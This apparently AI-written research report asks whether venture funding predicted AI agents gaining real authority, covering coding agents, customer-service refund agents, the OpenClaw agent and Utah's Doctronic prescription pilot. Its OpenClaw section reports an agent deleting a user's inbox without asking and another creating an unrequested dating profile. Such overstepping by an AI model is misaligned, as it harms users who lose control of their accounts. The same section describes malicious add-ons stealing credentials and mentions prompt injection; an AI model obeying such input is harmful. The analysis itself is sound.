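### Dates and verdict

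The last of the three dates is hard to determine because the companies do not publish when agents first merged or released code without approval. The best evidence comes from Claude Code in late 2025, when automatic approval of all actions was common, especially among experienced users. In October 2025, 14% of sessions were mainly for operating software. Unless users always went back to manual approval for that work, agents were by then routinely changing working systems without a person approving each step. Some users had probably given them this authority earlier in the year.

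The evidence is thinner for the startups' own agents. Cursor also lets users run commands without approving each one. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically with Devin, but does not specify whether anyone reviews the fixes before they go live.

The three dates are:

- **First large funding round:** April 2024, when Cognition raised $175 million. Counting Magic's round would move the date to February.
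- **Funding peak so far:** November 2025, when Anysphere raised $2.3 billion, the largest single round by either startup.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** late 2025 at the latest, in Claude Code.

Only the early funding rounds predicted the deployment of coding agents with real authority, and by at most about a year and a half. By the time of the largest rounds, customers were already paying hundreds of millions of dollars a year and many programmers had stopped approving each action the agents took.

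## Customer-service agents: wide deployment with narrow authority

AI agents now answer customers for banks, insurers, shops and phone companies, and some can pay a refund without a clerk's approval. Investors backed the startups selling these agents early on, and sales then grew quickly. But a shop's agent pays out the shop's money at the request of strangers, so the shop has more reason to restrict it than a programmer has to restrict a coding agent on a laptop.

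### Funding and revenue

Sierra, a San Francisco startup, has raised most of the money. Its founders are Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, and Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. They announced in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) that the company was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. That valuation is almost double the one in May, according to Stanciuc's *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (2026). Two of Sierra's main rivals are Decagon, also from San Francisco, and Parloa, which began in Berlin in 2018 and specialises in phone calls.

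| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Decagon | $65 million | – | – |
| October 2024 | Sierra | $175 million | $4.5 billion | $26 million at the end of the year |
| May 2025 | Parloa | $120 million | $1 billion | – |
| June 2025 | Decagon | $131 million | $1.5 billion | – |
| September 2025 | Sierra | $350 million | $10 billion | $100 million in November |
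| January 2026 | Parloa | $350 million | $3 billion | Over $50 million |
| January 2026 | Decagon | $250 million | $4.5 billion | – |
| May 2026 | Sierra | $950 million | Over $15 billion | $200 million |
| November 2026 | Sierra | $1.75 billion | $30 billion | Over $400 million |

Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's current contracts. Sierra's figures up to May 2026 are estimates from *Sierra*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) gives Sierra's own figure for May, $150 million. Sacra thinks the company had already reached that level in January. Parloa's revenue figure comes from domain-b's *German AI Startup Parloa Jumps to $3 Billion Valuation*.

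Smaller firms have raised large sums too. According to New Market Pitch's *How is the funding in the agentic AI market now?* (2026), the startup Wonderful raised $150 million at a $2 billion valuation, four months after raising $100 million.

Investors valued Sierra at about 170 times its annual revenue in October 2024 and about 75 times in both May and November 2026. The 2024 investors were betting on growth that had hardly begun, and revenue rose about fifteenfold over the next two years. In the 2026 rounds, which supplied about four fifths of all the money Sierra has raised, its valuation mostly kept pace with revenue, as Cognition's did.

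### One refund, step by step

Suppose the customer with the broken $60 kettle writes to a shop that lets its agent refund up to $100. The agent would work through roughly these steps:

1. It identifies the customer, perhaps by asking for an order number and sending a code to the email address on the account.
2. It reads the returns policy to find out whether a broken kettle qualifies and what proof the shop wants.
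3. It looks up the order to confirm the price and the delivery date, and to make sure the shop has not already refunded it.
4. It compares the $60 with the $100 ceiling.
5. It issues the refund and tells the customer. If the kettle had cost $160, it would instead pass the conversation to a person.

Real instructions can be more cautious. Torrez's *Refund and Return Conversations* sets out how one merchant's agent should handle refund and return requests. The agent first asks for photos of the item and, if the customer reports damage, a video of the unboxing. It then offers store credit, an exchange or a repair, and mentions a refund only as the last option. It must hand the case to a person if the refund is above a set amount, the customer threatens legal action, or a repeat customer has made several returns.

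### Who sets the limits

The company that deploys the agent sets the limits, usually through its customer-support team. For Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, the team describes the process in plain language and adds fixed code for steps that need precision, such as checking a refund against a maximum amount. Decagon's software similarly turns written instructions into a structured workflow. Sierra tells customers that they define the goals and guardrails, while its software builds and tests the agent.

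A refund limit is much firmer when fixed code enforces it. A persistent customer might talk a language model into an exception, but persuasion has no effect on code that rejects a $160 refund because the limit is $100. The code still relies on the model's input, though, so if the model accepts a faked photo of a broken kettle, the refund will pass the check.

A company can also leave the decision to its staff. Intercom lets companies make Fin pause until an employee responds. They can set how long Fin waits and who takes over if nobody responds. If Fin has to pause for every refund, it has no real authority over the money.

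Some of the demand for agents with more authority comes from the companies that use them. According to Stripe's *Decagon AI decreases costs for customer support operations by 65%*, one of Decagon's customers asked for help with cancellations and refunds in 2024. Decagon then connected its agents to Stripe's billing tools, though the customer still had to decide how much the agents could refund.

Even an agent that issues refunds without human approval may have little discretion. Online shops were already paying some refunds automatically, under fixed rules, before they used language models. If the customer proves the purchase and the price is under the ceiling, the agent may be applying the same rule as an online returns form while making the request more convenient for the customer.

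### What counts as resolved

Vendors often measure their agents by the resolution rate, the share of conversations that an agent finishes without a person. Intercom reports that more than 7,000 teams use Fin and that its average rate has reached 67%. Many vendors also charge by the resolution, so the definition affects their income. Mitchell (2026), in *Outcome-Based Pricing Models*, compares the definitions and list prices:

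| Product | What counts as a resolution | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms it, or leaves without asking for a person within 24 hours | $0.99 |
| Zendesk | The customer does not return within 72 hours | $1.50 |
| Crescendo | The ticket closes and the customer became more satisfied during the conversation | Typically $1.50 |
| Salesforce | The customer confirms it | $2.00 |
| Sierra and Decagon | Each contract has its own definition | Not published |

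Mitchell adds that many call centres are stricter than all of these vendors and treat a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days.

Vendors usually count a conversation as resolved if the customer stops replying. Intercom charges for an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after an answer, even in frustration, but removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. It also charges $0.99 for a successful handover to a company's staff if the company designed the procedure to end that way, but leaves the handover out of the resolution rate.

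A vendor can also raise the rate by changing the formula. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the company used to count only verified resolutions, in which further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Since May 18 it has added "contained" ones, in which the agent handled the request and no person got involved:

Old rate = V ÷ (U + A + C + V)

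New rate = (C + V) ÷ (U + A + C + V)

V and C are the numbers of verified and contained resolutions, A is the number of conversations that a person completed with the agent's help, and U is the number in which the agent did nothing useful. If 1,000 conversations include 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained ones, 300 completed by a person and 100 in which the agent was no use, counting contained resolutions raises the rate from 40% to 60%, though the agent works as before. Zendesk warned customers to expect an increase and continued to bill only for verified resolutions. It also recalculated up to two years of past data, so its own charts are consistent, but anyone comparing a 2025 report with a 2026 one could mistake the change in formula for an improvement in the agent.

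### What customers and researchers find

Customers who check their own conversations sometimes find fewer real resolutions than the vendor counts. In the comments under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one customer reports checking 100 tickets and finding about 30 that the agent had not really resolved. On Intercom's forum, a customer put its rate of confirmed resolutions at close to 30% (Intercom Community). That rate isn't directly comparable with Fin's 67%, because many satisfied users leave without confirming that their issue was resolved. Such a company's true rate probably lies between its confirmed rate and its total rate.

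Another dispute was over billing when an employee steps in. Intercom had told customers at an event in May 2025 that it would not bill for a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. In the thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), Intercom corrected this and said it does bill unless the customer asks for more help. Intercom can therefore bill for a wrong answer that an employee notices and corrects before the customer complains.

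Other customers report clear gains. New Market Pitch cites a study by Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, in which one deployment of a new support agent increased the share of customers who served themselves by 29 percentage points, and customer satisfaction also rose. People chose to publish these complaints and successes, so they are not a reliable guide to the average result.

Resolution rates also don't measure authority. If an agent resolves 670 of 1,000 conversations, it may have answered 670 questions about delivery times or paid 670 refunds. Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution in both cases, so its revenue doesn't measure authority either.

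Sierra's pricing could be better evidence because the company charges for results such as a paid insurance claim or a completed loan. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) argues that this works only when the software is highly autonomous and the result can clearly be credited to it. But it also says that how the work gets done can change, including whether a person is involved, so a human adjuster may still have reviewed a paid claim. Paying by outcome is also rare so far. Mitchell cites an HFS Research survey in which 76% of large buyers of customer-service software were open to it, but only 5% had signed such a contract by July 2026.

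### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, provided the best-known figures for a single deployment. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time employees. Customers resolved their enquiries in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

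The figure of 700 measures the volume of work. Klarna's announcement listed refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes among the subjects the assistant handled, but did not give the number of conversations in which the assistant moved money or changed an account. An assistant can "handle" a refund question just by telling a shopper when the money will arrive. Klarna was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to present itself as an efficient user of AI.

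In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again, starting with a small trial of remote staff on flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a person. Many commentators took this to mean that the AI assistant had failed.

Klarna kept using the assistant, though, and reported in November 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. Klarna therefore entered 2026 with an assistant that did more work than at its launch, and with staff available to customers who wanted to talk to a person. The reversal was about how many staff Klarna needed, and is little evidence either way about what the assistant is allowed to decide.

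Klarna also fits poorly with the idea that venture funding predicts deployment. Its assistant was in wide use eight months before Sierra's $175 million round, and Klarna built it with OpenAI rather than buying it from a customer-service startup. A forecaster who waited for large funding rounds in this field would have noticed the spread of these agents late.

### Why a company answers for its agent

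In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.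 It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The chatbot could not issue refunds, but its mistake still cost the airline money. An agent that can issue refunds adds to that risk because it can pay a mistaken claim before anyone at the company sees it. If an agent pays 100,000 refunds a year and 1% are wrong, a $100 ceiling on each refund limits the loss to $100,000, while a $1,000 ceiling allows up to $1 million. A ceiling doesn't prevent false promises, so a company also has to restrict what the agent may offer, for example by having it quote the policy instead of summarising it.

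The ruling does not force companies to keep a person in charge, because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts and the sum was tiny. A company could reasonably decide that a few wrong refunds cost less than paying clerks to check every refund. It would then have reason to let agents settle small claims alone and leave large ones to people, as the refund procedures above do.

### Have the limits widened since 2024?

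Customer-service agents now handle a wider range of tasks. CMSWire reports that agents built with Sierra's software have moved beyond order tracking and password resets to mortgage applications, insurance claims and subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Sierra's agents became able to ask customers, during a conversation, for permission to connect a bank account. The American insurer Guardian will use Sierra's agents for about a million calls a year about dental benefits, as well as for payments and claim checks (Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*).

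These changes give agents more access and more sensitive work, but not necessarily more authority to make decisions. An agent can collect the documents for a mortgage without approving the loan, and a customer has to agree before the agent can connect a bank account. Guardian's "claim checks" could mean telling a caller whether a claim has gone through.

Higher refund ceilings would be better evidence, but companies' ceilings aren't public. Vendors describe how to set a ceiling but don't publish the ones their customers choose. Companies have a good reason to keep them secret, since a fraudster who knew that an agent would refund up to $100 without human approval would keep claims below that amount. Ceilings may well have risen since 2024, but outsiders have no way to check.

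The agents have become much more capable in that time. In June 2024 Sierra's researchers published τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated shop and airline customers under a written policy. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks. By late 2025 the best models completed over 95% of the telecom tasks in a successor to the test.

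In 2024, a customer-service agent could handle the same request differently from one day to the next, which gave shops a strong reason to tightly limit its authority. That reason has since weakened, but shops still face fraud and liability, which a more accurate model does not eliminate. If these are now the main obstacles, further funding for better agents will do less to expand their authority than past funding did to spread their use.

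### Dates and verdict

The date an agent first paid a refund without approval is uncertain. Decagon's customer asked for refunds in 2024, but neither Decagon nor Stripe gives the day an agent first paid one as a normal part of the service. February 2024, when Sierra launched and announced $110 million in funding, would be the better starting date if one counts all the money it had raised by then.

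The three dates are:

- **First large funding round:** October 2024, when Sierra raised $175 million.
- **Funding peak so far:** November 2026, with Sierra's $1.75 billion round.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** probably 2024 or 2025, when agents began to issue refunds within set limits.

This case counts as a successful prediction, but a limited one. Funding predicted the startups' sales well, and their agents gained standing permission to make small payments at most about a year after the first large funding round, and possibly before it. The much larger investments of 2026 came with more customers and more kinds of work, but there is no public evidence that the agents are allowed to make bigger decisions.

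## OpenClaw: an agent with wide permissions and no venture funding

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's own computer, sends messages and operates accounts, and by default runs commands without asking for approval. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025 without raising venture money. OpenClaw's users decided for themselves how much to let it do, and many let it do a great deal. With a customer-service agent, the shop makes that decision, for example by setting how much the agent may refund.

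### How it spread and who paid

In 2023, Steinberger left an earlier company that made PDF software in a reported €100 million exit. *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first prototype of OpenClaw took an hour. Steinberger released it as Warelay on November 24, 2025, and was calling it Clawdbot by early January. After Anthropic complained that the name infringed its trademark, he renamed it Moltbot on January 27 and OpenClaw three days later.

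Interest grew quickly that week, helped by the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. By early February more than 145,000 people had starred, or bookmarked, the project on GitHub, and its traffic had peaked at 2 million visitors in a week. It had 247,000 stars by March 2 and more than 370,000 by August.

Nobody has published a reliable count of users. In July OpenClaw announced that there were "4.5 million new claws" every week, but did not define a claw. The figure probably counts downloads, since that many new users a week would add up to more than 58 million in three months.

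The project cost little to run. Roytburg reports that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, or $120,000 a year, which is less than 1% of the average funding round for an agent startup in 2025. Users supplied their own computers and usually paid an AI company for the model.

Investors showed interest once the project was popular. In February, Steinberger wrote on the blog steipete that people were asking how they could invest. He said OpenClaw could become a huge company, but that building one was "not really exciting for me". He joined OpenAI instead, after hearing from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among others. According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026), OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would keep supporting OpenClaw inside a foundation.

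The nonprofit foundation introduced its first ten full-time staff in July. Its largest donor is the University of Michigan, and OpenAI is another major donor. Donors receive no shares, so their money is not venture funding.

### How it works

OpenClaw connects an AI model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's, to the user's files, browser, accounts and messaging apps. It has no model of its own. For example, the owner of the shop that sold the broken kettle might install it on the office computer, connect WhatsApp and email, and leave the browser logged in to the payment account. The owner then sends it a WhatsApp message asking it to deal with complaints. OpenClaw passes the message to the model, along with saved notes and a list of tools. The model chooses a tool, such as one that opens the inbox, and OpenClaw runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model's output indicates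 that the job is done.

The agent also wakes on a schedule to check whether anything needs attention, so the shop's agent could find and answer the kettle complaint while the owner was asleep. As of April 2026, OpenClaw's documentation set the default interval at 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. A later version replaced these checks with a "Proactive check" that the user can edit or delete like any other scheduled job.

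Users can extend the agent with add-ons called skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with code attached. Anyone can publish one on ClawHub, the project's public directory.

### What it may do by default

According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any command on the computer, read and change files, use the network and, once connected to a messaging service, write to anyone. OpenClaw's security pages explain that, by default, an agent with messaging tools can also carry a conversation from one service to another. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) adds that when the agent opens a web page, it may inherit the user's logged-in sessions, including those for email and bank accounts.

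By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's own machine without asking for approval, whereas Claude Code asks first. The project calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience, and its security guide of May 2026 describes the same default. Users can make the agent ask every time or forbid commands altogether. The guide advises them to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

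Whether anyone can undo an agent's action depends on what the agent is connected to. A shop owner may have a backup of a deleted file but cannot recall a message sent to a customer. Permissions also tend to last. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) warns that they can stay valid across sessions and allow later actions that the user did not expect.

The damage from an error also depends on the user's accounts. If the shop's agent had the payment account open in its browser, the only limit on refunds would be the account's own. Anyone who can message the agent can use its permissions, so a stranger's request can lead to an action on the owner's computer. The guide assumes that the model can be manipulated and tells users to limit the damage in advance.

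OpenClaw gains real authority when a user connects it to email, payments or other services and leaves it to act.

### What users let it do

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from January 31 to April 26, 2026. They used an AI model to pick out first-person accounts and label what mattered to each writer, which left 73,093 posts to analyse. In a sample they read closely, users "kept widening what the agent could touch". One user was working on getting the agent a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital".

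The study's figures imply that fewer than 3% of the posts were mainly about approval steps or other points where a person intervenes, compared with 13% about the agent's resource use and cost. One user discovered that the agent's scheduled checks for due tasks were incurring charges 48 times a day.

Users were happiest with what the agent did on its own. Among posts mainly about this, 77% described the user's wish as met, compared with 44% of posts mainly about what the agent could access. Users apparently knew about the risks and accepted them for the convenience. However, the sample leans towards enthusiasts, and one prolific writer can account for many posts. The posts are also self-reports, and some users had only begun to set up the powers they described.

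### Exposed computers and unsafe add-ons

*ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach over the internet. More than 30,000 of them had serious security risks, and attackers could have taken control of over 15,000 through known flaws. These figures measure exposure, and most of the exposed computers may never have been harmed.

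Researchers also found faults in the software unusually often. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, more than six a day. Each advisory describes a weakness and often leads to a repair, and the total partly reflects how many people were looking.

The add-ons did more direct damage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers published add-ons that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed only a text file and an account more than a week old to publish one. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 harmful add-ons confirmed by hand. The broadest count is in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), by Koc, Rivera and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA.

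| Malicious add-ons | Date | How counted |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | Early February 2026 | Audit by the security firm Koi, reported by Koc and colleagues |
| At least 1,184 | By February 5 | Traced to twelve accounts, one of which published 677 |
| 76 | Published in May | Confirmed by hand, with many flagged add-ons left unchecked |
| 206 of 67,453 | May 31 | Automated verdicts in Koc and colleagues' data |

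The malicious share was 12% in Koi's audit and 0.3% in the May data, but the methods differ, so the drop doesn't show how much safer the directory became. Koc and colleagues also warn against using their data to estimate how common malicious add-ons are. Their automated review labelled another 25,504 add-ons "suspicious", often because they requested powers that would be dangerous if misused. The three scanners behind the verdicts rarely gave the same verdict, and all three flagged only 0.69% of add-ons.

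### Unwanted actions

In the best-documented accident, an agent deleted a user's entire email inbox without asking. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* traces the deletion to a routine feature that compresses the earlier part of a conversation when the conversation grows too long for the model. Compression can remove a rule that exists only as text in the conversation, and in this case it removed the safety instructions.

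Another user, a computer science student named Jack Luo, told the agent to explore services built for AI agents. It created a dating profile and began screening matches, which Luo had not asked for. Neither case involved an attacker. The same security paper cites an audit in which the agent did something unsafe in every test where the user's request was ambiguous.

Nobody has counted such incidents systematically. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) comes closest, with 162 posts about security among more than 25,000 from Reddit forums on OpenClaw. That is under 1%, but users can't report thefts they haven't noticed, and some of the posts are warnings rather than reports of harm. The evidence shows that agents took consequential actions without approval, but it is too thin to show how often those actions went wrong.

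### Bans, then products

Employers and governments reacted within weeks. Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026) links to a February story about Meta and other AI companies restricting OpenClaw over security fears. In March, China restricted its use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments there offered support to businesses building on it.

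Large companies soon built their own versions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but a few months later Microsoft announced Scout, a set of always-on business agents that run on OpenClaw's code. NVIDIA released NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw together with NVIDIA's own open models and a more secure environment. Tencent assigned full-time staff to the project. Little of this internal spending will appear in venture data.

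*OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by late August public interest had fallen well below its March peak. The project was nevertheless busier than ever. 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) ("OpenClaw's biggest update ever is here, and the fading lobster gets a big result") reports that version 2.0, released on August 30 after almost seven weeks without an update, contained work by 933 contributors. The release is aimed at teams and companies, and it added approval controls, roles with different permissions, and stronger sandboxing, although the sandbox is still off by default.

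The software company Red Hat became a sponsor of the OpenClaw Foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*). Another release followed in October. OpenClaw's authority may well narrow as companies adopt it, because an employer has more to lose than a hobbyist from a deleted inbox or a mistaken payment.

### Why funding data could not have foreseen it

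In January 2026, venture databases had no investment in OpenClaw to record because no company was selling shares. One person with savings could afford to build the product because AI companies had already trained the models. Adept had raised $415 million partly because it was training its own models.

OpenClaw also needed little money to get permissions. Users could give it access to their own email accounts in an afternoon, without regulatory approval or a sales team to persuade them, so there was less for a large funding round to pay for.

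OpenClaw also spread too fast for funding data to predict it. It went from obscurity to 145,000 stars in about two weeks, while data firms publish their counts after each quarter ends. Even if Steinberger had accepted the investors' offers in February, the round would have come after users had adopted OpenClaw. After it spread, some investors in China looked for companies that might profit from the "lobster trade", which may have contributed to the rise in agent rounds there in the first half of 2026.

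### The money behind the models

A defender of the forecast can reply that venture money paid for OpenClaw indirectly. Most of OpenClaw's early appeal depended on capable models, and investors had put tens of billions of dollars into Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2025. The $24.2 billion that agent startups raised that year also reflected a belief that agents would soon act for people, and OpenClaw's users proved it right.

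The first part of the reply is largely correct about causes. Without that investment, a good enough model would probably have arrived later, although users can also run OpenClaw on models that NVIDIA paid for out of its profits. But the same investment helped fund the models used by every agent built on Claude or GPT, including agents that nobody used. A forecaster could not have used it to predict that a free program would spread before the funded rivals' products, or that its users would skip the approval step. If model funding counts as a prior signal for every agent, almost no deployment can count as a miss for the forecast.

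Progress in the models was a better clue. The best score on OSWorld, a test of office work on a computer, doubled between July and October 2025, just before Steinberger's first release. This would have suggested that someone could soon build a useful personal agent, but not who would build it or how much access people would give it.

### Dates and verdict

The three dates are:

- **First large funding round:** none.
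- **Funding peak so far:** none, since the foundation takes donations and sells no shares.
- **First routine consequential action without prior human approval:** early 2026, when users were connecting OpenClaw to their accounts and leaving it to run.

OpenClaw counts as a deployment that venture investment failed to predict. Agent funding rose in 2025, before OpenClaw, but none of the money went to it, so an investor following the funded startups would have been watching the wrong companies.

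## Prescription renewals in Utah: authority granted by a regulator

OpenClaw's users could give an agent access to their own accounts, but patients cannot authorize an AI system to prescribe, because the law reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians. In January 2026 Utah announced that it had waived some legal restrictions on prescribing for Doctronic, a startup whose AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Its agreement with the company allows renewals without a doctor's prior approval, but only after a first phase in which doctors check every renewal. Seven months after the announcement, the service was still in that phase.

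### What the state agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI products. The office's director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the waivers are for products without a "good regulatory pathway", sometimes because current law forbids them.

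The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed on October 23 and 24, 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or to discipline the doctors whose names appear on them. The waiver covers nothing else Doctronic does. Patients can still sue the company, and either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time.

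The agreement set a 12-month term and let Doctronic request one extension of up to 12 more months. The first term therefore ended in late October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. There is no public record of an extension or a suspension since then.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and ibuprofen to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a treatment or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

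The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but in the same memo the office proposes requiring current laboratory results for patients who take them. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug has since come off the list, probably flecainide.

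### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient in Utah has run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. To renew the prescription on Doctronic's website, the patient confirms that they are in Utah, names the drug, chooses a Utah pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

The agreement requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with an AI. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software then reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient's identity. If it can't, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical help.

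Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has side effects, allergies or new illnesses, or takes other medicines. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the drug may be causing harm. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

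If the AI approves the renewal, the prescription goes to the pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. A pharmacist who has doubts can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. In the first phase, a doctor must also approve the prescription before the pharmacy receives it.

*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system declined a reporter's request for a normally eligible drug and offered a video call with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently, so the refusal may have been correct.

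Much of what the AI knows about a patient's health comes from the patient. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. The policy office concedes in its memo that full medical records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still decided not to require access to them, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free telehealth visit, and that Doctronic record the reasons of any who decline.

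The office also notes that Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval, usually for 30 days. Doctronic's permission would go further by letting a system that never sees the patient in person issue routine renewals of up to 90 days.

### When doctors stop approving each renewal

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

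| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The AI system would first have real authority in Phase Two. A doctor would still review every renewal, but possibly after the patient had started taking the pills.

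Press accounts describe the phases differently from the agreement. Axios and Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) report that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement lists nine classes, so that rule would mean 2,250 reviews instead of the agreement's single threshold of 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two, which is closer to the agreement's Phase Three. The office can amend the plan in writing, so either account might reflect a later change.

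The agreement also sets no pass mark, though Doctronic has to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds only that the system must show "consistent safety" before Phase Two.

Utah's second renewal pilot, agreed with the startup Legion Health in March 2026, covers psychiatric drugs and has stricter rules than the first. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

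### The first five months

In May the state published Doctronic's early results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

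Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven that a doctor wanted to look into further. It also sent about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

Fierce Healthcare reports a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and usually found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor apparently did not recheck the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could only raise the rate. For the same reason, the results don't establish the state's claim that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

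Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard Utah set for Legion. The results give percentages but not the number of renewals. If they covered 250 requests, about 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the true agreement rate could be from about 87% to 95%, given sampling error. The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has since started an independent evaluation.

There is less published evidence on errors and complaints. About three months after launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. The office had received some customer-support inquiries unrelated to safety, but did not say how many. It also had no robust evidence yet that the service helped patients. Doctors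 approved every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be without them.

### Objections and replies

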